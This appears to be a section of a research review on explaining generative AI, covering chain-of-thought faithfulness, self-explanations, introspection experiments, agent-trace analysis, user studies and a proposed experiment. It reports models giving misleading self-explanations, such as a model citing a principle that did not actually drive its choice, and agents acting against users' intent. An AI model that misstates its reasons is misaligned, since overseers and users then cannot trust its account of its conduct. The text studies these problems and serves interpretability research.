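Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether written reasoning causes an answer by giving models chains of facts about invented words. A prompt might state that the guide of Blick is Grunkum, the home of Grunkum is Tavo, and the home of Morvel is Pesh, then ask for the home of Blick's guide. The model should write "Grunkum" as its first step and then answer "Tavo". The researchers changed the first fact so that another run produced "Morvel", recorded the model's internal activity at that word, and copied it into the original run at "Grunkum". If the answer became "Pesh", the written step had carried its content into the answer. This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changed, because disrupting the model could also change it.

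In the model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers copied the same activity to a random position. Editing the written word instead produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how faithful the reasoning is.

That conclusion is doubtful because copying activity is an imperfect intervention. It replaces the activity at one layer but leaves the original word in the text. Even copying a changed fact into the prompt gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Changing the text is arguably a more direct test of whether the text causes the answer. By both methods, most steps mattered in this model. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that passed the copying test fell from 68.4% in chains of two facts to 29.7% in chains of six.

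The experiment used small models, simple lookups, and instructions to write down every step. It shows that written reasoning can be a working part of the computation, but it doesn't show how often this is true of a legal argument or a long piece of code.

*Why2Speak* (2026) examines when models that decide whether and how to intervene form the reasons they state. In cases where the base model stated an incorrect type of intervention, a probe's prediction matched the stated type 25.8% of the time before the reasoning and 40.4% afterwards. The paper infers that the model constructs its explanation while reasoning rather than reporting an existing internal state. This inference is less well supported for a version trained for accuracy with reinforcement learning, where the match rate in these cases was 51.2% both before and after the reasoning.

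### Do self-explanations predict behaviour?

An explanation can also prove its worth by helping someone predict what a model will do with a similar input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the decision for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

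(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the score is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

However, 5–15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

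Mayne and colleagues compare their approach to LIME and SHAP, which also try to capture how a model behaves around a given input. All three use the same standard of correctness. They also explain the same kind of output, since every decision in the study was a binary classification. The study therefore shows that self-explanations can be useful when a language model acts as a classifier.

Open-ended outputs are a harder test. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents searched ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour and investigated it by editing the prompt. In one conversation, a function had parameters named "max" and "min", and Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30. In another, a comic story turned into one of psychological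 decline because the prompt contained the words "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", it remained a comedy. Both findings are counterfactual explanations of the familiar kind, and checking them did not require a new standard for generated text.

The team trained models to write explanations like these about their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of new edits but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific claims that were false. The team also tested three tools for reading internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, and none improved a strong model's predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but one tool's descriptions stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

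Self-explanations look better for yes-or-no decisions than for open-ended text, but the form of the output may not be the reason, because the two studies also differ in their models, training and prompts.

### Reports of internal states

A model could explain itself accurately without examining itself if it has learned how similar models tend to behave. Researchers say a model has privileged access when it uses information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. They usually test for this by training one model to explain itself and a second model, on the same data, to explain the first.

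*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a large advantage for self-explanation. The task was to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question, and what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B got this entirely right 8.9% of the time without training and 83.4% after training, while a Llama model with the same training got it right 58.1% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues used a closely related pair of models but asked about edits to ordinary conversations, and found that the other model did as well as the one explaining itself.

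Similarity between models may account for some of the advantage. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, models described what activated the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, about the same as the older, closely related Llama-3-8B (77.0) and higher than Qwen3-8B (70.3). *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a similar finding about models' judgements of language, where similarity between models largely explained the apparent benefit of self-report.

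A more direct test plants a known state inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept only about 20% of the time. They reported it before writing anything from which they could have inferred it, though other details in their reports may have been invented.

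In one of these experiments, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it did not belong, then asked Claude about it. Claude called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier internal activity, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's account of its own output therefore depended on its internal activity, so a researcher could produce a false account by altering that activity.

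*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found this ability in openly available models too. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma3-27B reported injected thoughts about as often when there were none (42.3%) as when there were some. After that training, its false reports disappeared. Suppressing the internal direction associated with refusing requests then raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false-report rate to 7.3%. The parts of the network that detected the injection were largely separate from those that named the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise argues that noticing an injection does not depend on its content.

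Such detection may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had detected injections often reported one here too. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance when it could choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and neither. The paper also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well.

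Researchers still disagree about whether language models have privileged access to their internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) favours the view that models process information about these states before reporting on them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) reports a more negative result from an experiment that injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable where the answer formed. The model could learn to name the state perfectly, but without such training its reports of pain did not exceed those in comparable control conditions, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, and adds that people also confidently give reasons for their choices that demonstrably did not cause them.

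Under Lindsey's definition of introspection, a model's report on its internal state must be accurate and must change if that state changes, which is close to what XAI researchers already mean by faithfulness. The new requirement is that the state affect the report by an internal route, through a representation of the state itself. XAI researchers do not require this of LIME, which works entirely from outside the model. But this requirement concerns how the model arrived at its explanation. A customer who asks why a letter refuses a refund needs an explanation that is true of the letter, whether it comes from introspection or from an experiment on the prompt.

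### Classifiers that gave reasons

Verbal explanations are also older than chatbots. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that named the species of a bird in a photograph and wrote a sentence about the features that supported the label, such as a red eye. The part that wrote the sentence was given the label, so the sentence could not have caused the decision. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which describe how a model reached its output, from justifications, which describe evidence compatible with that output, and chose to produce justifications.

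Two years later, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced *e-SNLI*, a large collection of human-written reasons for a classification task. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence says that a man is playing a guitar on stage and the second that he is asleep, the label is "contradiction", and the reason might be that nobody can play a guitar while asleep. One of their systems chose the label, then wrote a reason. Another wrote the reason first and passed only that text to the component that chose the label, so the chain Z → X → Y held by design.

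Classifiers therefore had both kinds of verbal explanation before reasoning models existed. The components that wrote those explanations were themselves generative, as a defender of a separate framework could point out, but the output they explained was a label. A diffusion model that draws a picture, by contrast, leaves no written reasoning. Whether a verbal trace is available depends on whether the system writes text along the way, not on whether its task is generative or discriminative.

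Reasoning models still differ from the earlier systems, which learned to imitate reasons that people had written for one task. A reasoning model writes about almost any task without a collection of such reasons. It can also use the intermediate results it has written down to solve problems that it could not solve in one step. In this respect, its chain of thought resembles the printed traces of early rule-based programs, but it records only the part of the computation that the model put into words.

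A long chain of thought is itself a generated output with many parts, so it may also need explaining. Someone who learns that a model recommended surgery because it wrote "the tumour is probably aggressive" may next ask why it wrote that. The cause might be the scan, the training data or a chance choice of words several paragraphs earlier. Reading the trace therefore gives more information but leaves this further question, to which methods such as ContextCite and sampling with fixed random numbers still apply.

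### What an agent's log can explain

A complete log of an agent's actions establishes that it cancelled a flight, which booking it named and what the airline's system returned, even if the agent's written reasoning misstates why it cancelled. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend checking an agent's stated intentions against such logs, and their experiments are the main empirical evidence for explaining agents by their traces.

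The study first tested two text classifiers that sorted job advertisements into IT and other work. It measured how similar the ranking of influential words remained after slight changes to the inputs, where 1 means an identical order. The score was 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word counts and 0.61 for a neural network. These scores measure stability, and a stable explanation can still be unfaithful.

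They then collected traces from language-model agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. GPT-5 read each trace and marked whether it contained any of six kinds of fault. It did not see whether the task had succeeded, although a trace may give that away. The results for the airline tasks were:

| Fault | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% |
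| Acting against the user's intent | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departing from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Failing to notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and runs with this fault succeeded about half as often as runs without it. Using a tool incorrectly was more common in successful runs, which Chaduvula and colleagues attribute to minor errors that agents could recover from.

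These percentages do not match the paper's reported totals of 28 successes and 22 failures. All twelve fit 31 successes and 19 failures instead. For example, 52.6% is 10 of 19 and 19.4% is 6 of 31. A difference as large as the one for state tracking would occur by chance about 3% of the time, according to an exact test on the implied counts. The chance that at least one of the six faults would show a difference this unlikely is roughly 15% if the faults are independent. The web tasks provide even less evidence about what distinguishes success from failure, since the agent succeeded at only two.

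Finally, Chaduvula and colleagues tried to connect the two approaches. They trained a simple model to predict from the six fault labels whether an airline task had succeeded, then applied SHAP to that model. Intent, state tracking and tool use influenced its predictions most. From this, they concluded that attribution cannot diagnose a particular failed run.

The experiment does not support such a general conclusion, because the researchers did not run attribution on the agents. SHAP explained a separate predictor whose input was six yes-or-no labels, without any of the tickets, messages or tool results, so it could not have found the message that misled an agent. The classifiers and the agents also had different tasks and underlying models. The researchers asked which words had influenced a classifier's label, but asked what had gone wrong in an agent's run. A fair comparison would apply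 both methods to the same failed runs.

Attribution can in principle be applied to an agent. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong booking at its sixth step. The cancellation is a short piece of generated text, so leave-one-out scoring can test how each earlier message and tool result affected it. If removing a search result from the second step makes the cancellation much less likely, that result is a plausible source of the error. Attribution cannot establish that the cancellation was wrong, because that judgement requires the user's request and the airline's rules. The fault labels provide that judgement, but they do not show what caused the fault.

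Chaduvula and colleagues' own proposal for reporting explanations supports this more modest reading. Their "Minimal Explanation Packet" has the same parts for a classifier and an agent: an explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and some check on its reliability. For a classifier, these might be word scores, the advertisement and a stability test; for an agent, a trace, the tool results and a replay of the run.

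### Agents that do not generate text

Researchers studied how to explain behaviour over many steps before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Such an agent might play a game or steer a robot without producing any text or pictures. Many of these agents estimate a value Q(s, a), the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s.

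Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used these values to choose which moments of a long run to show people. They scored each state by

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the gap between the best and worst available actions. If every move in a maze leads to about the same reward, the moment is unimportant. If one move leads to safety and another to a ghost, it belongs in the summary. This is a way to explain a trajectory by selecting from it, much as someone reviewing an agent's log looks for the decisive step.

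Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) explained an agent's individual choices by splitting the expected reward into meaningful parts. Suppose a delivery robot values a short route at 8 for speed and −5 for safety, and a long route at 4 for speed and 0 for safety. The totals are 3 and 4, so it takes the long route. The explanation is that the gain of 5 in safety outweighs the loss of 4 in speed. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) used a causal model of how an agent's actions led to its goals to answer "why" and "why not" questions about its play in the strategy game StarCraft II. In a study with 120 participants, these explanations worked better than two simpler kinds.

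None of these systems is generative in the everyday sense, yet people also ask "Why this action now?" and "Where did the run go wrong?" about them. That supports drawing the line between static and agentic systems, as Chaduvula and colleagues do.

Language-model agents make these questions harder to answer. The robot has a short list of routes and a learned value for each, so an explanation can compare the chosen route with every alternative. An airline agent can write any message or fill in a tool's fields with any text, and it usually has no table of values to show a researcher what it gave up. Its written reasoning may list alternatives, but if that reasoning isn't faithful, they may not be the ones it actually considered.

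## What people ask about generated outputs

The argument for a separate framework assumes, among other things, that people ask different questions about generated outputs than about labels. Researchers can check this by collecting people's questions about both kinds of system. Two studies that share an author, Q. Vera Liao, allow a rough comparison.

### The XAI Question Bank

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) started with existing XAI methods and listed the questions each could answer. Feature attribution, for instance, explains why a model made a certain prediction. The resulting XAI Question Bank had nine categories. Six covered the model's logic: how it works overall, why it made a prediction, why it did not make another, what would happen if the input changed, which changes would produce a different prediction, and which would leave the prediction the same. The other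 three covered training data, output and performance.

They then interviewed 20 designers and related specialists at IBM about the AI products they worked on, most of which supported analysis or decisions. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere, such as a request for an article summary. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change over time, what a term meant and what other users had experienced. The designers reported the questions second-hand, so the list may not match what users would have asked.

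People therefore asked questions that XAI methods could not answer even when the systems mostly made predictions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found a larger mismatch. Its participants could question a chat system about one of two older kinds of explanation, a list of feature scores or a plot of how a prediction changes with one feature. The explanation on the screen could not answer 77.5% of their queries. With feature scores, the most common unmet need was to know what action to take. However, a version of the system that could offer a second explanation did so for 65.2% of the unanswered queries. This kind of gap can arise without any generated output, and it may call for another existing method.

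### Questions about code generators

*Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes nine workshops with 43 software engineers, data scientists and other technical staff at a large technology company. Participants imagined being Alex, an engineer whose team had just received an AI system. Depending on the workshop, the system translated code between programming languages, completed unfinished code or wrote code from a description in ordinary language. The researchers showed participants real output from such systems and asked what Alex would want to know.

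They sorted the questions using the Question Bank and an older scheme by Lim and Dey for applications that respond to their surroundings. The 11 resulting categories, from most to least common, were:

| Category | What participants asked about | In the Question Bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What requests the system can handle | No, but in Lim and Dey's scheme |
| Output | What the system can produce | Yes |
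| How | How it works in general | Yes |
| Performance | How good and how fast it is | Yes |
| How to | How to change a request to get better code | Yes |
| Control | How to set preferences | No, but in Lim and Dey's scheme |
| Why or why not | Why it produced certain code | Yes |
| Data | What code it learned from | Yes |
| System requirements and impact | What hardware it needs, where people may use it | No |
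| Limitations | What it cannot do | No |
| What if | What would happen with a different input | Yes |

Only two categories, hardware requirements and limitations, appeared in neither earlier scheme, and they are weak evidence that generation raises new questions. People can ask about hardware requirements for any software. Sun and colleagues suggest that questions about limitations arose because code generators have such complex inputs and outputs. But designers in Liao's study had already reported that users wanted to know a system's limits, including what kinds of mistake it makes. The Question Bank lists these questions under training data and performance.

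About 16% of the questions fell into the "input" category, including whether to describe a whole problem in one sentence or break it into smaller pieces. Sun and colleagues point out that the input to decision-support systems is often fixed. A loan applicant, for example, cannot get a better result by rewording their income. However, one designer in Liao's study described users who wanted to know how a system extracted information from clinical notes so that they could write their notes differently. This kind of question seems to depend on whether people write the input themselves, so it can arise for a text classifier but not for an image generator that has no prompt.

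Questions about why the system produced certain code were only the seventh most common, whereas the designers in Liao's study often ranked "why" questions among the most important. Users of generative systems might care less about individual outputs, but the difference could also come from timing. Alex had only just received the system, and Liao's designers said that people tend to ask about data and output when they start using a product, and ask "why" after surprising results. It would be fairer to compare users of both kinds of system at the same stage.

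In the second half of each workshop, participants discussed four features adapted from work on classifiers. Sun and colleagues chose the features by drawing on *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), which matched common questions to XAI techniques. One feature marked lines of code where the model was uncertain. Participants found this useful but also wanted to see the alternatives the model had considered, and to know whether it was uncertain about correctness or speed. Another feature highlighted the parts of the input that the model had used for a piece of code, and participants thought this would help them revise their requests.

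They also wanted to know which licence terms applied to the generated code. This question has no real counterpart for classifiers, since using a label such as "spam" doesn't require a licence. Answering it may involve tracing the code to training examples, but it also requires knowledge of copyright and contracts, which explanations of the model don't provide.

These workshops took place before chatbots and coding agents became widespread. Newer surveys have not sorted users' questions in the same way, so they cannot show whether the order has changed, but they show how much developers care about checking code. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) analysed responses from 860 Microsoft developers about the AI systems they wanted, and found that their needs overwhelmingly concerned verification. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25.0% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line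 of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) argues that coding assistants often explain what their code does but not why it suits the project or what the alternatives were.

Users may also ask about instructions they never see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) studies what people want to know about system prompts, the text a company uses to tell a chatbot how to behave. A system prompt can affect the tone, content and purpose of every answer, unlike a hidden cut-off score in a bank's classifier. The main obstacle to explaining its effects is secrecy, since attribution methods can score a disclosed prompt's sentences like any other part of the input.

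Non-engineers often ask more basic questions. Early sessions for *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) suggested that artists preferred simple, general explanations to detailed accounts of a particular model. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), non-experts discussing explanations of a model's predictions asked what a deep learning model was.

### Justifying a decision and checking a draft

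Someone denied a loan needs reasons they can contest or act on. A developer deciding whether to accept a draft program needs to know which parts may be wrong and how to fix them. The loan explanation justifies a decision about a person, while the developer's helps a user do a task. This can look like a difference between classifiers and generative systems because XAI researchers often use loans as an example and generative AI often writes drafts.

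Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, show that the difference also exists among decision-support systems. They interviewed 16 people about the AI systems they used at work and found that the explanations people needed depended on who made the decision and who had to answer for it. Doctors made the final decisions themselves and wanted explanations that helped them verify the system's suggestions. Bank staff had to tell customers about decisions an automated system had made, so they needed explanations they could pass on. When a system directed people's work, for example by setting their shifts, those people wanted to examine and challenge its patterns over time.

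Both uses of explanation therefore occur with both kinds of system:

| Use of the explanation | Classifier | Generative system |
|---|---|---|
| Justify a decision about a person | A model refuses a loan | A bank refuses a loan because of a report that a language model wrote |
| Help a user check a result | Software marks a possible tumour for a radiologist | An assistant drafts code for a developer |

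A generated draft gives its user more options than a mark on a scan, which a radiologist can accept or reject. A developer can keep most of a generated program and rewrite one function, or change the request and try again. Explanations of drafts therefore need to address specific parts. So do explanations of image segmentation maps, which users can correct region by region.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) separates explaining why an answer is correct from explaining why a model produced a certain text, which may involve its training data. Someone checking a fact mainly needs the first kind of explanation, so the quality of the evidence matters more than how faithfully the explanation describes the model.

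This is not new either. One designer in Liao's study worked on a tool that helped doctors choose treatments. The doctors wanted more discussion of the recommendation itself rather than an explanation of how the system had reached it. The designer therefore showed them relevant statements from medical papers, which is similar to how doctors look for evidence themselves.

### Explanations, sources and mistaken trust

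An explanation that helps users check an answer should make them more likely to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance and made half of its answers wrong. Some responses explained the answer with supporting details, and some included three links to sources.

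| Theta's response | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases. The scores in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong without help.

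The best design depends on how often the model is right. Since Theta was right half the time, sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, 52.6%, against 51.5% for sources and an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, sources alone would give 0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8 = 69.2%, and adding an explanation would raise it to 74.2%. The two designs would be equally good at a model accuracy of about 57%. These estimates are rough because people might trust a more accurate model differently.

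Explanations also reduced people's interest in asking more. When answers had no sources, adding an explanation lowered the share of people who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2% when Theta was right, and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong. Counting users' questions may therefore miss what they need to know, because a convincing explanation can stop them from asking.

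Sources also had limits. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's sources. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

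Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were correct 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with an inconsistent explanation and 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Users of a classifier that returns only a label have no such contradictions to notice. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight the contradictions in explanations.

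Written reasoning may not solve the problem. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants were worse at detecting a model's errors when they agreed with its reasoning more and trusted it more. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning traces overwhelming and checked steps by searching the web or using their own knowledge. People can also confuse support for an answer with an account of how the model reached it. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people treated ChatGPT's responses as at least somewhat faithful descriptions of its process, some because the responses included sources or steps.

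Kim and colleagues note that earlier experiments with other AI systems had also found that explanations could make people rely on wrong answers. Generative AI did not create this problem, though fluent text may make it worse.

### Two proposals for designers

The Jyväskylä reviewers criticised research on generative systems for borrowing too much from older XAI. In *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite criticism, calling current designs fragmented and "insufficiently grounded in established XAI research". Both criticisms can be true if researchers have borrowed older XAI's techniques but not its knowledge of how people use them.

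To fill this gap, Reinhard and colleagues reviewed 107 experiments on XAI and held two workshops with customer-service experts. They then built a prototype that answers questions about mobile phones from a database of 191 entries. It has seven explanation features, each of which they link to a type of human reasoning:

- links to sources
- highlighting of influential phrases
- similar cases
- suggested prompts
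- missing information that could change the answer
- a confidence score
- a chain of thought

Some types of explanation needed adjustment for the prototype. Explanations by example usually show similar cases from a model's training data, but the prototype takes them from its database. Its counterfactuals show what information a customer has left out, such as a software version, instead of changing an existing feature.

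Eight experienced users of generative AI tried the prototype while thinking aloud. They valued clickable sources but often found the similar cases cluttered and the counterfactuals unintuitive. Some asked for explanations of the explanations. They also complained that confidence was always high. The prototype calculates it from text similarity, which can show that a document is on topic but not that the answer is correct.

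The study shows that designers can build older types of explanation into a chatbot. It provides little evidence that these explanations help, because the sample was small and included no customer-service staff, and the study did not measure accuracy. Reinhard and colleagues also write that generative AI demands new approaches to problems such as invented facts, which puts them closer to the mixed view than to a pure extension view.

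In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose "Explanatory AI" as a complement to XAI. Suppose a system recommends changing a patient's medication, and SHAP gives scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. These scores describe the model's calculation, but a nurse may want to know why the change makes medical sense for this patient. Explanatory AI is meant to answer that question, using conversation, professional knowledge and language suited to the user.

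They distinguish explaining a model from helping a person understand a recommendation. They consider generative AI currently the best tool for the second task, but it does not have to be the system that made the recommendation. An ordinary classifier could recommend the dose, and a language model could explain the medical reasons for it. The proposal therefore supports a new purpose for explanations, but it does not make generative systems a separate thing to explain.

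Where appropriate, Meske and colleagues favour explanations that are plausible in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm. But if the model recommended the dose because of an error in the patient's record, a plausible medical explanation could hide the error. Jacovi and Goldberg described the same danger in their example of the judge. Meske and colleagues recognise that explanations must remain faithful and medically valid. They based their design principles on theory, fieldwork with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts. They illustrated the principles with mock-ups, so the effect on real decisions is still unknown.

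### Explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. According to *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, people have this right if a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

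None of these conditions depends on whether the system returned a score or wrote a report. A language model could fall under Article 86 if an organisation used it as part of a high-risk system, but not if it only drafted code for a developer. The paper presumes that explaining the system's role includes explaining why it produced an undesirable output for a particular person. But an organisation might also have to explain how much weight its staff gave that output, which no method for explaining models can reveal.

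The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models concern documentation and training content, so people can learn about a model from them without getting an explanation of any one decision.

### New needs or a new object?

Suppose a language model drafts a letter refusing a refund. The customer wants reasons, the employee who sends it wants to check the facts, and the developer wants to know why the model keeps citing an outdated policy. If each of these needs required its own theory of the system, a credit classifier would need several theories too, because applicants, bank staff and developers also want to know different things about it. Liao and colleagues found that needs varied with people's motives, their expertise, the stakes of the decision and the stage at which they asked. Most of these factors don't depend on the type of model.

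A defender of a separate framework can reply that some questions depend on the kind of output, whoever asks them. People can ask whether a passage is copied or what licence applies to it only when the output is open-ended, and asking which instruction shaped which paragraph makes little sense for a single label. These questions are good evidence that generative systems need more than a list of questions written for classifiers.

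These questions are weaker evidence for a separate theory. Attribution methods can already link instructions to paragraphs, and a link is correct if changing the instruction has the predicted effect. The licence question is partly about law, and whether a statement in the letter is true depends on facts about the world. Research on helping people check such statements may well need its own methods and measure of success, such as how often people reject wrong answers, but that measure applies equally to a radiologist deciding whether to trust a mark on a scan.

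## Experiments that could decide between the views

Few of the researchers discussed so far set out to test whether generated outputs need their own theory of explanation. A direct test must start with predictions that could prove false.

### Predictions that could fail

If the extension view is correct, the same method should explain a letter written by a model as faithfully as it explains a one-word answer from that model. Researchers may first have to choose a property of the letter to explain and run the model many times. If the explanation of the letter were still less faithful, that would count against the view.

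If the mixed view is right, long or random outputs should raise questions that explaining a label does not answer, and shared methods should answer them by the usual standard of faithfulness. This prediction would fail if there were no such questions or if shared methods did not answer them.

The separate-framework view makes the boldest prediction, that for some central questions about generated outputs, every adapted method should fail, and even an explanation that is faithful by the usual standard should be the wrong one. An adapted method that answered those questions well would refute the view.

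Supporters of any view could explain away a bad result. If an adapted method fails, someone can say that a better adaptation would have worked, and if it succeeds, that the question was never central. Researchers would therefore need to publish their methods and questions in advance, along with the size of gap they would count as meaningful.

### Why existing comparisons do not decide

When Chaduvula and colleagues compared job-advertisement classifiers with airline agents, they changed the model, the task, the length of the output and the question all at once. Any of these could account for the difference they found.

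Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, came closer to a controlled test by changing one element of the explanation at a time. One language model answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each, always choosing the most probable next token. Nguyen explained each token with Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes the input from a blank version to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way.

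When every earlier token could receive credit, the part of the answer the model had already written received 29% of it and the question received 25%. The rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens. Limiting credit to the prompt changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens considerably (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.63). Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its raw score changed the ranking about as much (a correlation of 0.57).

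Nguyen concludes that attribution for language models is not a straightforward extension of attribution for classifiers. The first result partly supports this, since a single label has no earlier output to which it could be attributed. The result about scores does not, because a classifier's label also has a raw score and a log-probability, and switching between them could reorder its features too. Without a classifier for comparison, the experiment cannot show how much of the instability comes from generation. It also involved no sampling, whereas Shilpika and colleagues calculated their scores with and without sampling, but for only seven prompts.

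### A proposed experiment with four conditions

A proposed experiment would use one language model with public parameters and 200 complaints to a bank, each containing six sentences that might affect whether the bank grants a refund. The model would either answer with one word, "refund" or "refuse", or write a letter of about 200 words. For each type of answer, it would either always choose the most probable token or sample, which gives four conditions.

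The prompts would differ only in a final instruction about length, which would receive no score. The property to explain would always be whether the bank grants the refund. A separate classifier would label the letters for this property, and people would check a sample of the labels, because classifier errors could look like failures of the explanation.

Every condition would use Shapley values. Six sentences can be kept or removed in only 64 combinations, so software can calculate the values without the usual approximations, using 12,800 versions of the complaints in each condition. The model may decide differently when it writes a letter, so the explanations need not match across conditions. Each explanation would be judged by how well it describes the model's behaviour in its own condition.

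The first measure is a perturbation curve. Software removes the six sentences one at a time, starting with the one that supposedly did most to favour a refund, and records how quickly the share of refunds falls. The area A between the starting level and the curve is larger when the fall comes early. Letters might react less than single words to any change in the prompt, which would shrink the area even for a perfect explanation. The score therefore compares the explanation's order with a random order and with the best of the 720 possible orders:

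score = (A_explanation − A_random) / (A_best − A_random).

If the average areas are 0.62, 0.30 and 0.70, the score is 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. The model has to write a new answer after each removal. Nguyen points out that writing a new answer tests something different from recalculating the probability of the original text, so all four conditions must use the same procedure.

The second measure is stability, the similarity between the rankings before and after someone rewords a complaint without changing its meaning.

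For the third, people see a complaint and the model's answer and predict whether a given edit to the complaint would change the decision. Half also see the explanation. The result is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanation delivers, as in the study of self-explanations by Mayne and colleagues. Each condition needs its own comparison group, because a letter already tells its reader more than a one-word answer does. Each edit should either clearly change the decision or clearly leave it unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if it moved it by at most 15.

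To remove sampling noise, researchers would run each version of a complaint 20 times and then 400 times, using one set of runs to calculate the explanations and another to test them. At 400 runs per version, the model would write 5.12 million letters. A gap that comes from noise should shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows. Researchers can check this procedure on the one-word answers, because software can read the exact probability of "refund" from the model.

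### What the results could mean

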